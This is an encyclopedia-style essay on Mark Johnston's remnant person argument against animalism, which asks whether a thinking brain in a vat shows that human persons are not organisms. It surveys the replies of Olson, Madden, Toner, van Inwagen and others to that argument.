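# Johnston's remnant person problem for animalism

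## What is the remnant person argument against animalism?

Animalism is the view that each human person is numerically identical with a human animal, a biological organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. In other words, you and the animal in your chair are one thing, not two. Animalists allow that there could be persons who are not animals, such as gods, angels or thinking robots, and that some human animals are not persons. Most animalists accept John Locke's seventeenth-century account of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times. They regard being a person as a phase, like being a teenager, that a human animal enters in early childhood and may leave by falling into a vegetative state.

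Animalists differ over what keeps an organism in existence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014), some hold that an animal lasts exactly as long as its life processes, such as metabolism and circulation, continue. Others hold that it lasts as long as its parts keep enough of the structure that suits them for life, so a fresh corpse is still the animal. Memories and character are irrelevant on both accounts.

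Neo-Lockeans think a person persists by psychological continuity, which means inheriting memories, beliefs, character and mental capacities from an earlier being. The animalist Eric Olson (2015) points out in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?* that this is a view about how we last through time, and it leaves open what we are. The most popular answer is the constitution view, on which a person is made of the same matter as an organism but isn't identical with it, as a statue is supposedly distinct from its lump of marble.

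The main argument for animalism is the thinking-animal argument. A human animal is sitting in your chair. It has your brain and behaves as you do, so it is thinking. You are the thinking being in your chair, so you are that animal. Olson (2003) argued in *An Argument for Animalism* that anyone who rejects this conclusion must deny that there are human animals, that they think, or that you are the thing thinking there. The last denial implies that there are two thinkers in the chair, and it is hard to see how you could know which one you are.

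The best-known argument against animalism is the transplant objection. Suppose surgeons put your brain into another man's head. He would remember your life and believe that he was you, and most people judge that he would be you. But the animal seems to stay behind with an empty head, just as it would stay behind if its liver were removed. If you would go with your brain while the animal stayed behind, then you are not the animal.

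### The argument

Mark Johnston, a philosopher at Princeton, published a different objection in 2007, in a paper called "'Human Beings' Revisited: My Body Is Not an Animal". It begins with the same operation but stops halfway, when the brain is out of one head and not yet in another. Olson had described a version of the problem ten years earlier and credits Johnston with developing it much more forcefully. In the account that Olson (2016), in *The remnant-person problem*, gives of it, the argument comes to this:

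1. If surgeons took out a person's brain and kept it alive, it could go on supporting thought and consciousness of the kind she had before.
2. Where there is thought, something is doing the thinking, and whatever thinks as she did is a person. So there is a person in the vat. Johnston calls her a remnant person.
3. The remnant person is not an organism. A detached brain is living tissue, but so is a detached liver.
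4. If animalism is true, the patient is the organism that stays behind with an empty head. So the remnant person is not the patient.
5. Either the remnant person existed before the operation or the operation brought her into being.
6. If she was already there, as a person, then there were two people inside one skin. There was only one.
7. If she was not, the surgeons made a person merely by cutting away the tissue that had kept a brain alive. Nobody can do that.
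8. So animalism is false.

Animalists can accept that the remnant person is a person and not an animal, since their claim is about us, with our usual limbs and organs. Those who state animalism as a necessary truth about human persons have more trouble with her, because a thinking brain cut out of a woman is arguably a human person. The main problem for animalists is explaining where she came from. Olson mentions a further worry, that if there can be human people who are not animals, it is unclear why one doesn't already accompany every normal human being.

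Johnston supported the claim about cutting by contrasting it with the removal of a huge tumour from a fetus's brain. The tumour keeps the fetus from having any mental life, and possibly from being able to have one. Removing it may bring a person in Locke's sense into being, and we can understand how, because the tumour was preventing this. The torso only supplies the brain with blood and oxygen, which a machine does instead in the story, so removing it doesn't remove an obstacle to mental life. So, Johnston wrote, "You can't bring a person into being simply by removing tissue from something", unless the tissue was suppressing mental life or the capacity for it.

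Johnston wrote here only of removing a torso, which leaves a severed head. Olson inserts the words "head and" so that the remark covers a bare brain. The bare brain is a clearer case, since an animalist might say that a severed head on life support is still an animal. Peter van Inwagen, another animalist, says this even of a detached brain. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids that dispute by using only the cerebrum, the upper brain, which in these stories supports thought but not breathing or circulation. Olson takes it to be clear that a cerebrum is not an organism, and the animal it came from can go on breathing without it.

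### Fission and the creation principle

Johnston's claim about tissue is too strong as it stands, and most of animalism's critics have to reject it. Olson takes this point from Paul Snowdon, who named animalism. In the imagined case of fission, surgeons transplant each half of one brain into a different head. Each recipient would remember the donor's life and take herself to be the donor. Since two people cannot both be the one donor, at least one of them is new. The surgeons have therefore brought a person into being by cutting, even though none of the tissue they cut away was suppressing anyone's mental life.

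Philosophers who think a person is extended through time and made up of temporal parts, much as a road is made up of stretches, can resist this. David Lewis held that in fission two people share their earlier parts and differ in their later ones, so the surgeons separate two people who existed all along. Everyone else who explains our persistence by psychological continuity seems forced to accept that a new person comes into existence.

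Olson proposes repairing the creation principle on Johnston's behalf by restricting it to sustaining tissue. On this version, you cannot bring a person into being merely by cutting away tissue that only sustained her. In fission the surgeons do more than this, since they also have to cut the hemispheres apart.

This repair is not merely ad hoc. The right hemisphere is half of the organ on which the donor's thinking depended, not life support for the left, so it would not be very surprising if dividing that organ changed the number of thinkers. Disconnecting a heart and lungs, once a pump has taken over from them, does not divide that organ. Still, the repaired principle is somewhat less compelling than the original. Its defender now admits that surgeons can make a new person by cutting harmless tissue, and must rely entirely on the difference between dividing the organ of thought and removing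 what surrounds it.

### Two patients and four people

Suppose surgeons remove Ruth's and Colin's brains and keep each alive in its own vat, where it supports thought. They then put Ruth's brain into Colin's head, connect the nerves and blood vessels, and let Colin's brain die.

Someone who has never read any philosophy will count two people in this story, though she may be unsure which of them wakes up at the end. The animalist seems to reach a different count. Ruth and Colin are both organisms. Ruth stays on the table with an empty head, and Colin lies there with an empty head until he receives the brain that used to be Ruth's. That leaves the thinker in Ruth's vat and the thinker in Colin's vat, neither of whom is Ruth or Colin.

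| | Before the operation | While both brains are out | After the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A normal human being | An organism with an empty head | An organism with an empty head |
| Colin | A normal human being | An organism with an empty head | A normal human being with Ruth's old brain |
| The remnant from Ruth | Does not exist | Thinks in a vat | Seems not to exist |
| The remnant from Colin | Does not exist | Thinks in a vat | Dies with Colin's brain |

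Four individuals are people at some time in the story, but all four are never thinking at the same time. While both brains are out, the only thinkers are the two in the vats, and the animalist and the newcomer to philosophy agree on that. But the animalist seems unable to say that those two thinkers are Ruth and Colin.

The third row of the table contains a problem that Johnston did not mention and Olson added. When Ruth's old brain goes into Colin's head, the person who wakes up is, according to the animalist, Colin. Colin was never a brain in a vat, so he is not the remnant who came from Ruth. The remnant can hardly be a second person under the same skin, and it is no easier to believe that she still exists but has stopped being a person. So it looks as if giving this radically maimed person the parts she was missing caused her to cease to exist.

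Olson therefore pairs the creation principle with a destruction principle: you cannot destroy a person merely by supplying her with sustaining tissue. If animalism is incompatible with both principles, animalists face a problem both when a brain is removed from a body and when it is put into one.

An animalist could simply accept these results, but Olson does not advise it. He observes that every important view has some surprising consequences, but thinks this one would be worse, a metaphysical mystery. He cannot explain why removing a brain should create a person or why putting it back should destroy one. Some followers of Aristotle may see no mystery. On their view, a working brain might count as a substance, a thing in its own right, only while it is detached, and a substance cannot stop being one and still exist. That would explain why the operation has to create somebody and then destroy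 her, but Olson finds the view hard to understand. He thinks animalists should deny that anyone begins or ceases to exist during the operation, and explain how that can be so.

### Why this is not the transplant objection again

The remnant person argument is easily mistaken for a version of the transplant objection. Francescotti (2021) reports the intuition that a detached brain of this sort would be a person, and the same person as before, so long as psychological continuity holds. An argument that started from that intuition would be a version of the transplant objection, which animalists can answer. The objection assumes that anyone who is psychologically continuous with you is you. Fission is a counterexample, since both recipients are continuous with the donor and they cannot both be her. Neo-Lockeans must therefore say that somebody in the fission story sincerely remembers being the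 donor and is mistaken, so they have little ground to object when an animalist says the same about the man who wakes up with your brain.

Johnston's argument does not use that principle. Its only premise about the remnant is that the cutting did not create her. If she is not new, and nobody else was inside Ruth's skin, then she must be Ruth, but that is the argument's conclusion rather than a premise. An animalist who believes that no animal can become a bare brain can explain why the remnant is not Ruth. This doesn't explain where the remnant came from, because animalism is an account of what normally embodied human people are and doesn't cover when remnants begin or end.

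Johnston assumes more than the transplant objection does in one respect, because he needs the brain to support thought while it is outside the body. The transplant objection requires only that the man who wakes up be psychologically continuous with the donor. He could be, even if the brain was entirely unconscious during the transfer, provided that it preserved whatever memory and character depend on, just as a patient can wake from deep anaesthesia with her memories intact. Olson points out that a brain could carry psychological continuity without being able to support thought once removed, and that philosophers take this ability for granted whenever they discuss brains in vats. He thinks somebody ought to argue for it, and grants it only to see what follows.

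Others are more confident. Duncan, in a review of *Animalism*, the 2016 collection in which Olson's reply appeared, writes of "empirical knowledge that a cerebrum alone can support thought", though he gives no example of one doing so. If no thinking goes on in the vat, there is no remnant person and no problem about her origin, but the transplant objection is unaffected.

The argument also moves from the presence of thought in the vat to the presence of a thinker. An animalist might reply that there are thoughts in the vat but nobody there to think them. Olson warns against saying this without a special reason, because if thoughts do not need thinkers, we begin to wonder whether there are any people at all, and that would be as bad for animalism as for its rivals.

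### Johnston's 2016 version

Johnston returned to the argument in "Remnant Persons: Animalism's Undoing", a chapter in the same 2016 collection, and changed its target. He now grants that we are animals and asks, "But so what?" (quoted in Duncan's *Animalism is Either False or Uninteresting (Perhaps Both)*). Johnston thinks animalism is a distinctive view of personal identity only if it implies that we could not cease to be animals without ceasing to exist. Moran, another reviewer of the collection, explains this using the idea of a substance kind, a kind that nothing can leave and still exist. Animalism in Johnston's sense includes the claim that *animal* is a substance kind.

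Suppose Ruth is an animal, as she seems to be. Surgeons reduce her to a cerebrum in a vat, and there is a person there. The surgeons did not create that person, and she was not a second person already inside Ruth, so she is Ruth. But she is no longer an animal. The same premises as before therefore lead to a new conclusion, that Ruth can stop being an animal and go on existing. This means "animal" does not name what she most fundamentally is. Johnston remains agnostic in the chapter about what does, but he has since proposed that we are essentially embodied wills.

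In the same chapter, Johnston attacks the method of cases, which tests theories of personal identity against our verdicts on imaginary stories. According to Duncan, Johnston thinks an implicit belief in immaterial souls shapes those verdicts, and recommends empirical inquiry instead. This fits a little awkwardly with his own argument about a cerebrum in a vat. Johnston would presumably reply that he relies on a general claim about what cutting can and cannot bring about, not on a verdict about who the remnant is, and Moran welcomes the argument as a change from the usual appeals to intuition. That seems about half right. The creation principle is more general than a verdict on a single case, and the tumour example gives it some explanatory support, but it is still persuasive mostly because the alternative sounds absurd.

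Olson distinguishes weak animalism, the claim that we are animals, from strong animalism, which adds that animals are essentially and fundamentally animals and that they persist through some physical continuity that has nothing to do with psychology. Johnston's 2016 conclusion contradicts only strong animalism. Duncan finds weak animalism uninteresting because, like the facts that we are digesters and are under twenty feet tall, it does not tell us what changes we could survive. Olson disagrees, arguing that if weak animalism were false, we would have to believe either that no organism ever thinks or that each of us shares her thoughts with an animal that is somebody else.

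Johnston may also be conceding less than he appears to. On Olson's reading, the 2007 paper used the word "animal" for something that an organism constitutes, not for the organism itself. If Johnston kept to that usage, we could all be animals in his sense without any of us being an organism. In *Surviving Death, Again*, Johnston (2024) still gives the remnant person problem as his objection to van Inwagen's view that we are identical with our animal bodies. A weak animalist who takes the concession at face value can accept the whole 2016 argument and say that Ruth, an organism, has become a thinking cerebrum. The animalist then has to explain what has happened to the human organism that is still breathing on the operating table.

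## If the animal stays behind, who is doing the thinking?

Most animalists think that the organism still breathing on the operating table is Ruth, yet something seems to be thinking in the vat. They could say that the thinker is Ruth, her old brain, or somebody new made by the surgeons, or that there is no thinker.

### Thinking with a brain in another room

Madden (2011), in *Externalism and Brain Transplants*, developed an account on which Ruth is the thinker. She still uses her brain although it is no longer part of her, so her thinking takes place entirely outside her skin. Olson calls this the remote-thought hypothesis. It requires no extra people, because Ruth thinks with the brain in one vat and Colin with the brain in the other. When surgeons connect Ruth's old brain to Colin's body, it becomes part of Colin and its thoughts become his.

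The model comes from externalism, the view that what a thought refers to depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In the standard example, someone unknowingly travels to a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes. At first her word "water" still refers to what she drank at home, but after enough years it refers to the local liquid. Madden treats the word "I" in a similar way.

In Olson's reconstruction, the argument begins with an idea drawn from Donald Davidson. Thoughts refer to whatever the best interpretation of them assigns, and a good interpretation credits the thinker with as much knowledge as possible. Suppose the beliefs in the vat include "I was born in a certain village", "I went to the primary school there" and "I can reach the light fixture without a ladder". These are true if "I" refers to the animal on the table but false if it refers to the brain, since brains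 do not go to school. So the beliefs are about Ruth, and Madden infers that they are Ruth's beliefs.

Some new beliefs, however, will be true of the brain and false of Ruth. If technicians attach a camera to the rim of the vat, the thinker may come to believe that she is in a room with a vat in it, although Ruth is lying in another room. But a lifetime of older beliefs outweighs this new one.

Madden's last inference is open to doubt. Olson points out that, according to most philosophers who believe in temporal parts, a person's present stage can think "I fell off the roof" without referring to itself. The stage did not exist when the fall happened, and "I" refers to the longer-lived person it belongs to. If an "I"-thought can refer to something other than its thinker, the brain could be thinking thoughts about Ruth, and we could not learn who is having them by working out what they refer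 to.

Madden also concedes that if the brain remains in the vat long enough, it will acquire so many beliefs that are true of it and false of Ruth that "I" will come to refer to the brain. The brain then becomes the thinker, and there is a remnant person distinct from Ruth after all. Olson thinks this brings the original problem back. Strictly speaking, the creation principle survives, because nobody is cutting anything away when the brain becomes a person, but it is not much better to say that a brain can become a person by spending long enough in front of a camera.

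The account also makes thinking extrinsic, so whether a thing is thinking can depend on what happens outside it. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, describes a case that shows how awkward this can be, though he uses it for a different purpose. Someone removes an animal's cerebrum and destroys the rest of the animal while a single train of thought runs from start to finish in the vat. If Ruth, on the table, was thinking the first half of that thought, it is hard to see who finishes it. Madden has since come to favour a different reply, on which the animal goes with its cerebrum.

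### Ruth in two pieces

Perhaps Ruth is in both rooms. On the view Olson calls scattered animalism, removing her brain makes her a disconnected object, consisting of the brain in the vat and the body on the table. She may no longer be an organism, but she is still Ruth, and the thoughts are hers because the brain is still part of her. Nothing the size of a brain is ever a person. If the brain later goes into Colin's head, it becomes part of him and stops being part of her.

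The body on the table is a bigger problem than Ruth's being in two pieces. Noonan observes in *Plenitude, Pluralism and Neo-Lockean Persons* that we already believe in things with disconnected parts, such as rock gardens and the USA. But the body is breathing and circulating blood, so it may well be an organism, and it is smaller than the scattered Ruth. The surgeons then seem to have created an organism by removing an organ, and they would destroy it by putting the organ back. Colin's operation does the same, which makes four organisms instead of the expected two.

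Another problem is logical. Once the brain belongs to Colin, Ruth is supposed to consist of just the body on the table. But a moment earlier that body was only a part of her, and two different things cannot become identical.

Olson's most telling objection uses a replacement brain. Surgeons leave Ruth's old brain thinking in its vat and put a new brain in her head. The new brain is now part of a living organism that is either Ruth or a part of Ruth. Since a part of a part of Ruth is a part of Ruth, the new brain is hers either way. If the old brain is hers too, she has two, and surgeons could move the second into a vat and give her a third, and so on without limit. If the old brain is no longer hers, it must have stopped being a part of her when the new one went in. It still supports thought, but the thinker is not Ruth. The animalist then has to explain how this remnant person came into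 existence when the surgeons did nothing to the old brain.

### A brain that becomes a person

The obvious candidate for the thinker in the vat is the brain itself. On this view, which Olson calls remnant cerebralism, the remnant person is Ruth's brain, which existed before the operation and will exist after it, so the surgeons don't create or destroy anybody. But to avoid putting two people inside Ruth's skin, the animalist has to say that the brain was not a person until it was removed. The story still contains four people, and turning a nonperson into a person by removing a torso is hardly easier to believe than creating one.

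One possible explanation for why the brain was not a person before its removal is that it could not think then. But it seems to have had everything a thinker needs, including nerves running to the eyes and muscles and, if it matters, the right sort of history. If it can think in a vat, only the surrounding flesh can have stopped it from thinking before. A healthy body would then suppress the mental life of its own brain, though not of the whole animal, much as a tumour suppressed the mental life of a fetus in Johnston's example. Madden finds it strange that flesh should prevent a brain from having experiences when the fluid in a vat does not.

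Some animalists have other reasons for denying that brains in heads think. They need them because the thinking-animal argument assumes that there is only one thinker in your chair. According to Moran, Stephan Blatti argues in the 2016 collection that only whole human animals can properly be said to think. Moran wonders whether facts about what we can ordinarily say could settle whether something is conscious. In the same book, Madden uses a theory that explains consciousness in terms of representation to argue that a conscious being must have a brain with a certain natural function, and that the whole animal meets this condition but its parts do not. Moran rates this among the best arguments in the collection.

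These arguments may protect the thinking-animal argument, but they don't seem to help with the remnant. Moving a brain from a head to a vat doesn't make it a whole human animal or give it a brain of its own. Whatever disqualified it from thinking inside Ruth probably disqualifies it in the vat too, and if so, the thoughts there again belong to no one.

Olson considers another answer, taken from Michael Burke. Perhaps the brain was thinking all along but did not count as a person, because no person can be part of another person. Philosophers call such a property maximal. Being a house is plausibly maximal. All of a house except its porch is not a second house, but it would be a house if a storm carried the porch away. On this view, the surgeons make Ruth's brain a person merely by ensuring that it is no longer part of one. This explains why the number of people rises to four, though nothing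 begins to exist or starts to think.

This answer is neat, but it has serious drawbacks. If the brain does the thinking, Ruth thinks only in the derivative sense of having a part that thinks. Yet she is supposed to be the person, and the rule that no person is part of another does not explain why the person is Ruth rather than the brain. It would follow that the mental properties we associate with people strictly belong only to things that are not people. Olson thinks this would make the disagreement between animalism and the brain view merely verbal, a dispute about which of two objects the word "person" applies to, when both sides accept that the objects exist.

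If Ruth's brain could also think, that would also weaken the main argument for animalism. When Ruth thought that she was an animal, her brain would have the same thought about itself and would be wrong. Madden asks what right she would have to assume that she is the one whose thought is true.

### No brain in the vat

An animalist could avoid these questions by denying that there is a detached brain, a view Olson calls brain eliminativism. On this view, the vat contains particles arranged like those of a brain, but they do not compose any larger thing. No single particle can think, so there is no remnant person whose origin needs explaining.

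Organisms consist of particles too, so the animalist needs a reason to believe in animals but not in brains. That requires a general account of when smaller things compose a bigger one. Some particles compose an object when each of them is part of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the object overlaps at least one of them. If particles never composed anything, there would be no organisms and animalism would be false. If any particles always composed something, then those in the vat would too, and Olson thinks animalism also fits badly with this view.

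Van Inwagen's rule lies between these extremes. Particles compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life. It follows that living organisms are the only objects with parts. There are no chairs, although there are particles arranged in the shape of chairs.

In Noonan's account, van Inwagen begins his argument with a handshake. Two people who shake hands do not bring a third object into existence, even if someone glues their hands together or melts their flesh until no boundary is visible. A carpenter who makes a chair does no more than this to pieces of wood, so van Inwagen argues that the carpenter doesn't bring a new object into existence either.

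Noonan rejects the starting point. Van Inwagen challenges readers to imagine creating something by gluing snakes together, and Noonan replies that one could make a whip by gluing a few short ones together. If the same rules should apply to people and planks, we can conclude that there are many more objects than we usually mention, rather than far fewer. This reply seems fair unless one already doubts that chairs exist.

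The rule may not get rid of the remnant. It does so only if the activity in the vat is not a life, and van Inwagen himself would count a detached brain as a badly maimed animal. By hypothesis, there is also still thought in the vat. Olson suggests that the particles might produce it collectively, without any one thing thinking. An opponent could then say the same about the particles in your chair, but the thinking-animal argument needs the animal in the chair to be thinking. Olson defends the view only by saying that, though drastic, it is not obviously worse than the others.

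### A new person after all

Patrick Toner finds this way of defending animalism ugly. He mentions Dean Zimmerman's complaint that heads are as much a part of common sense as animals are. In *Hylemorphic Animalism*, Toner (2011) offers a way to keep both. He is a hylomorphist. Following Aristotle and Aquinas, he thinks that an organism is a compound of matter and form, where the form makes the matter one living thing of a particular kind. On his version, a substance has only one such form and cannot have other substances as parts. So Ruth has a head and a brain, and she thinks with her brain much as she types with her fingers, but neither her head nor her brain is a thing in its own right while it belongs to her.

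Toner combines this with Boethius's classic definition of a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. According to Skrzypek (2024), in *Reduce, Reuse, or Recycle?*, these two doctrines let Toner answer the remnant person problem without denying that brains exist. A brain in a head is not a person, because it is not a substance.

In *Hylemorphism, remnant persons and personhood*, Toner (2014) argues that hylomorphism escapes Johnston's argument but other forms of animalism do not. The Aristotelian reasoning that Olson found hard to understand implies that a substance in the vat cannot be the mere part that was in Ruth's head. The substance is therefore new, and because it thinks, it is a person. On this view, the surgeons have created a person by cutting away sustaining tissue, so the creation principle is false.

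Toner's view also supports this unwelcome result, because on that view such changes happen constantly. When an animal dies, one substance ceases to exist and at least one other begins, so the corpse did not exist before the death. Rooney (2025), in *Hylomorphism and Persons in Odd Situations*, gives the smaller example of an oxygen atom, which stops being a substance when it becomes part of a molecule in someone's blood. If joining and separating regularly have this effect, the remnant person is not an exception.

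But few people who don't already accept this theory of substance will adopt it just to account for a brain in a vat. Toner grants that the hylomorphic account of personhood seems to have some very implausible implications. He holds that a permanently vegetative human being still has a rational nature, because that belongs to her kind. Ruth is therefore still a person as she lies on the table, and so is Colin. This means the hospital contains four people while both brains are out, including two who have existed for only a few minutes but seem to remember their childhoods.

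Not all hylomorphists agree with Toner. Rooney argues that an animal could survive the loss of everything but its cerebrum. If so, no new person has to come into existence. Toner also insists that hylomorphism is a form of animalism, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that it falls somewhere between animalism and neo-Lockeanism.

Eric Yang argued in 2020 that any kind of animalist can reject some of the key assumptions behind the problem. That would be an advantage over the replies of van Inwagen and Toner, which are available only to people who share their views about composition or substance. Rooney refers to Yang's paper while arguing that a human being reduced to a severed head would still be an animal for as long as it kept functioning.

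### Caring about whoever has your brain

Olson has also tried to explain why we are so inclined to say that Ruth goes where her brain goes. According to Noonan, Olson's explanation is that the recipient of her brain has, in Derek Parfit's phrase, "what matters" in her survival, although he is not her. Ruth has the same reason to care about the recipient's welfare as she ordinarily has to care about her own, and he is the one we should hold responsible for what she did. For practical purposes he is the same person. We wrongly assume that only identity could matter in this way, so we conclude that he must be Ruth.

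Noonan doubts that an animalist is entitled to this. Parfit argues that identity is not what matters by comparing fission with a botched version, in which one of the two transfers fails and only one person wakes up. He thinks you lose nothing if the second transfer also succeeds. But on his description you survive the botched operation and cease to exist in the successful one, so your own survival cannot be what you cared about.

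Both steps are open to dispute. Van Inwagen wrote that he would probably choose total destruction in a year over being divided now. And if you cease to exist only because the other half of your brain was also transplanted successfully, your survival depends on what happens to somebody else. Van Inwagen rules that out, and Olson has called the requirement behind it "a startling claim". Animalists have a further problem with the argument. On their view, the donor stays behind with an empty head in both operations, so the contrast Parfit needs is missing. An animalist could still say that Ruth ought to care about the recipient, but would need a different argument.

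If Olson is right about what matters, Ruth has good reason to hope that the thinker in the vat is comfortable, and we can understand why people say that the thinker is Ruth. But we still don't know whether that thinker existed last week. Johnston's premise was that the surgeons did not create the remnant, and whom Ruth should care about has no bearing on that.

In 2024, Madden reviewed the possible accounts of the remnant's origin and thought that none seemed very satisfactory. Olson admits that the proposals he discusses are "a bit wild" and wishes he had a better one. He writes that the problem "is serious and has no really satisfying solution".

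## Could a human animal survive as a head, a brain or a body of inorganic parts?

Another reply is that the person in the vat is Ruth. On this view, she is an animal that has survived losing most of its body, much as people survive losing a leg. No new person has come into existence for the animalist to explain. Whether an animal could survive such an operation depends on how much the surgeons remove.

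### From a head to a whole brain

Most people would accept that you could survive as a head. *Animalism and Brains* (Pruss 2007) describes the operation in stages. A machine takes over pumping blood through your head. Surgeons then cut your spinal cord at the neck, so you feel nothing below it, though you can still see and hear. Your torso now supplies your brain with neither oxygen nor sensation, and you could watch in horror as the surgeons cut it off. Later they replace your eyes with cameras and your ears with microphones, and remove the rest of your head bit by bit until only the brain remains. It is hard to find a stage at which you would stop existing.

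Someone might reply that you would then consist of a brain and a lot of machinery. Pruss argues that a device isn't part of an animal if the animal's body neither nourishes nor maintains it. If the motor in the machine that replaced your heart failed and a doctor turned the shaft by hand, the doctor would not become part of you.

So far this concerns what you could survive, but an animalist must also show that an animal could survive it. Pruss therefore looks for a limit on how much of an animal prostheses can replace. Size and weight can't set that limit, since a mammal with enormous legs could survive losing them. He suggests that functional complexity matters, and that a working substitute for a brain would be more complex than one for the rest of the body. He admits that this measure is rough, but it also applies to other primates and perhaps to all mammals, so he has not invented it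 just to get the right answer about us.

Van Inwagen and Olson gave a more directly biological reason for thinking that a human animal could survive such losses. According to Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, van Inwagen allowed in *Material Beings* (1990) that a human organism could become a severed head or even a bare brain, because the brain could still coordinate its own activities with suitable life support, while the body it came from could not. Olson wrote in *The Human Animal* (1997) that a head on life support is an organism because it keeps "its capacity to coordinate and regulate its metabolic and other vital functions", even if it can no longer carry out all of them. Much of this capacity belongs to the brainstem, which controls breathing, heart rate and blood pressure and is part of a whole brain. Losing most of the body's mass does not rule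 out survival. Hermida borrows the example of a grossly obese cat that could survive losing three quarters of its mass, most of it fat.

If this is right, a whole brain in a vat is easy to explain. While her brain is in the vat, Ruth is a very small organism, and the body on the table, which cannot breathe without a machine, is not an organism. When her brain is put into Colin's head, she gets a full-sized body again, and the person who wakes up is Ruth. There are two organisms and two people throughout.

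Olson no longer seems to think so. In 2016 he wrote that nothing can be a detached brain at one time and an organism at another, and he cited medical evidence that a human being can survive longer without a brain than without a liver. If a body can stay alive for a while without a brain, the brain's control over it may matter less than van Inwagen supposed.

### A cerebrum without a brainstem

The cerebrum version of Johnston's argument does not depend on the answer. When the surgeons leave the brainstem behind, the biological test that favoured the head favours the body on the table, because the cerebrum in the vat can think but cannot regulate any vital functions. Olson therefore doesn't count the cerebrum as an organism. Pruss sets this case aside and thinks it less plausible that we could survive as an upper brain.

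Hermida accepts the biological test but draws a different lesson from it. She argues that the brainstem also gives the organism a primitive feeling of its own internal state. She concludes that we are essentially sentient organisms, and that neither a brain transplant nor a cerebrum transplant would separate a person from her animal. This is a principled reason to say that Ruth remains on the table, where she may still feel something. But if a cerebrum can think on its own, we still need to explain where the thinker in the vat came from.

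### Ceasing to be an organism

An animalist who wants Ruth to be that thinker has to say that she has stopped being an organism. Olson calls this accidentalism, the view that we are animals but could cease to be animals without ceasing to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers instead accept that all animals are essentially animals, though it cites a 2024 paper by Hermida for the opposing view. Her dissent may not help the animalist here, since in 2023 Hermida held that we are essentially organisms, and a cerebrum is not an organism.

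Olson wrote in 2016 that he had never met anyone who believed accidentalism, but several philosophers have since argued that animalists can accept it. Lim (2018), in *Strategy for Animalism*, compares the operation with losing a finger. Both make you smaller, though the operation leaves you the size of a brain. On this view, the thing in the vat is Ruth, not the organ that used to be inside her. Lim therefore need not say that a part of Ruth has become Ruth, but it is unclear what happened to the organ.

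Olson thinks accidentalism is unprincipled. An animal doesn't go with its liver when surgeons remove it, and the cerebrum seems to matter no more to an animal's continued existence. The body on the table is a bigger problem, because its heart and metabolism never stopped, so it seems to be carrying on the life Ruth had that morning. If Ruth is in the vat, that life has continued without the organism whose life it was.

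Accidentalism also has the same counting problem as scattered animalism. The breathing bodies that Ruth and Colin leave behind seem to be two extra organisms, which the surgeons made by removing an organ and would destroy by putting it back. Olson thinks that anyone who accepts all this might as well give up the original creation and destruction principles.

Francescotti (2021), in *Animalism with Psychology*, argues that this sounds worse than it is. Moving a cerebrum doesn't start or end a life. There are two sets of vital processes, Ruth's and Colin's, and the accidentalist says only that each passes from one organism to another. We know this can happen, he argues, because when an organism splits in two, both resulting organisms continue its life, but they cannot both be the original organism.

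The comparison is imperfect because Ruth's life does not split. The cerebrum takes none of her breathing or circulation with it, and an undivided life is normally excellent evidence that the same organism is still there. Francescotti replies that we cannot assume this in the unusual case where a thinking cerebrum also has a claim to be her, because the two sides disagree about exactly that. He also mentions Madden's comparison with plant cuttings, in which a small piece of a plant might be the original while the much larger remainder is new. That may be right, but most gardeners would call the cutting the new plant.

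*The animal, the corpse, and the remnant-person* (Sauchelli 2016) tries to remove the mystery with a view called phase animalism. On this view, each of us is a parcel of matter, and being a human animal is a phase the parcel goes through, like childhood. This works well for corpses. When Ruth dies, a parcel of matter stops being an animal and becomes a corpse, and nothing new appears. When surgeons remove her cerebrum, the parcel separates into a large part and a small one, and the small one is a person. Sauchelli finds this unmysterious because it consists of particles moving apart.

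Johnston and the animalists agree about the particles but disagree about whether the person in the vat existed last week. Sauchelli describes her both as possibly the same person as before and as a new one. He also suggests that an animalist should say "I" would survive a transplant as the unconscious animal, while "the person" would go with the upper brain. But if Ruth was the person and Ruth is on the table, it is hard to see how the same person can be in the vat.

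### Hybrid accounts

Accidentalists need an account of when we persist that doesn't require us always to be organisms. Hybrid accounts count both biological and psychological continuity. Francescotti sets out a simple one that Simon Langford published in 2014. Langford calls us "bio-psycho-continuers" because, in cases without branching, we can persist by either kind of continuity. You were once a foetus because you are biologically continuous with it, and you could enter a vegetative state for the same reason. If surgeons removed Ruth's cerebrum and destroyed the rest of her, she would go with the cerebrum. But if they let her body live, the cerebrum in the vat would be her psychological continuer and the body on the table her biological one. Langford's condition doesn't cover this case, because it involves branching.

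If we drop the restriction, Ruth ends up in both places. *The Hybrid Account of Personal Persistence* defends a similar either-or condition and deals with branching by holding that two people were there all along. One could then go with the cerebrum while the other stayed with the body. This view is consistent, and believers in temporal parts already say something like it about fission. But Johnston rules it out at the start of his argument, on the ground that Ruth was the only person there.

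Another option is to say that psychological continuity takes priority whenever the two kinds of continuity diverge. Francescotti quotes Olson on an awkward consequence. Suppose the surgeons keep Ruth's cerebrum thinking for an hour and then destroy it. On this view, she is in the vat for that hour. Afterwards the living body is the only continuer left, so she jumps across the room into it.

Madden raises a related worry. If a surgeon destroys Ruth's cerebrum at once, the body on the table is Ruth in a vegetative state, but if the surgeon saves the cerebrum in a vat, the same breathing and circulation belong to a new animal. Madden finds it strange that something happening in the vat could make this difference. He also thinks a rule favouring psychology looks contrived to fit our intuitions, unless there is a biological reason for it.

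In *Human Persistence* (2016), Madden argues that animalism, naturally developed, supports the view that we would go with the cerebrum. On his account, one of us persists if and only if enough of the capacities characteristic of a human animal continue without a break along a dominant path. These capacities include digesting, ageing and fighting infection, as well as remembering, planning, solving problems and even blocking light.

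In his 2024 book, Madden notes that organisms keep themselves in existence by many mechanisms, which vary from kind to kind. A bacterium tends to keep swimming while the chemicals around it are becoming more favourable, and otherwise tumbles at random. Humans adjust to their surroundings with perception, memory, language and social learning. Thinking is therefore one way a human animal maintains itself, which makes it less arbitrary to treat the cerebrum differently from the liver.

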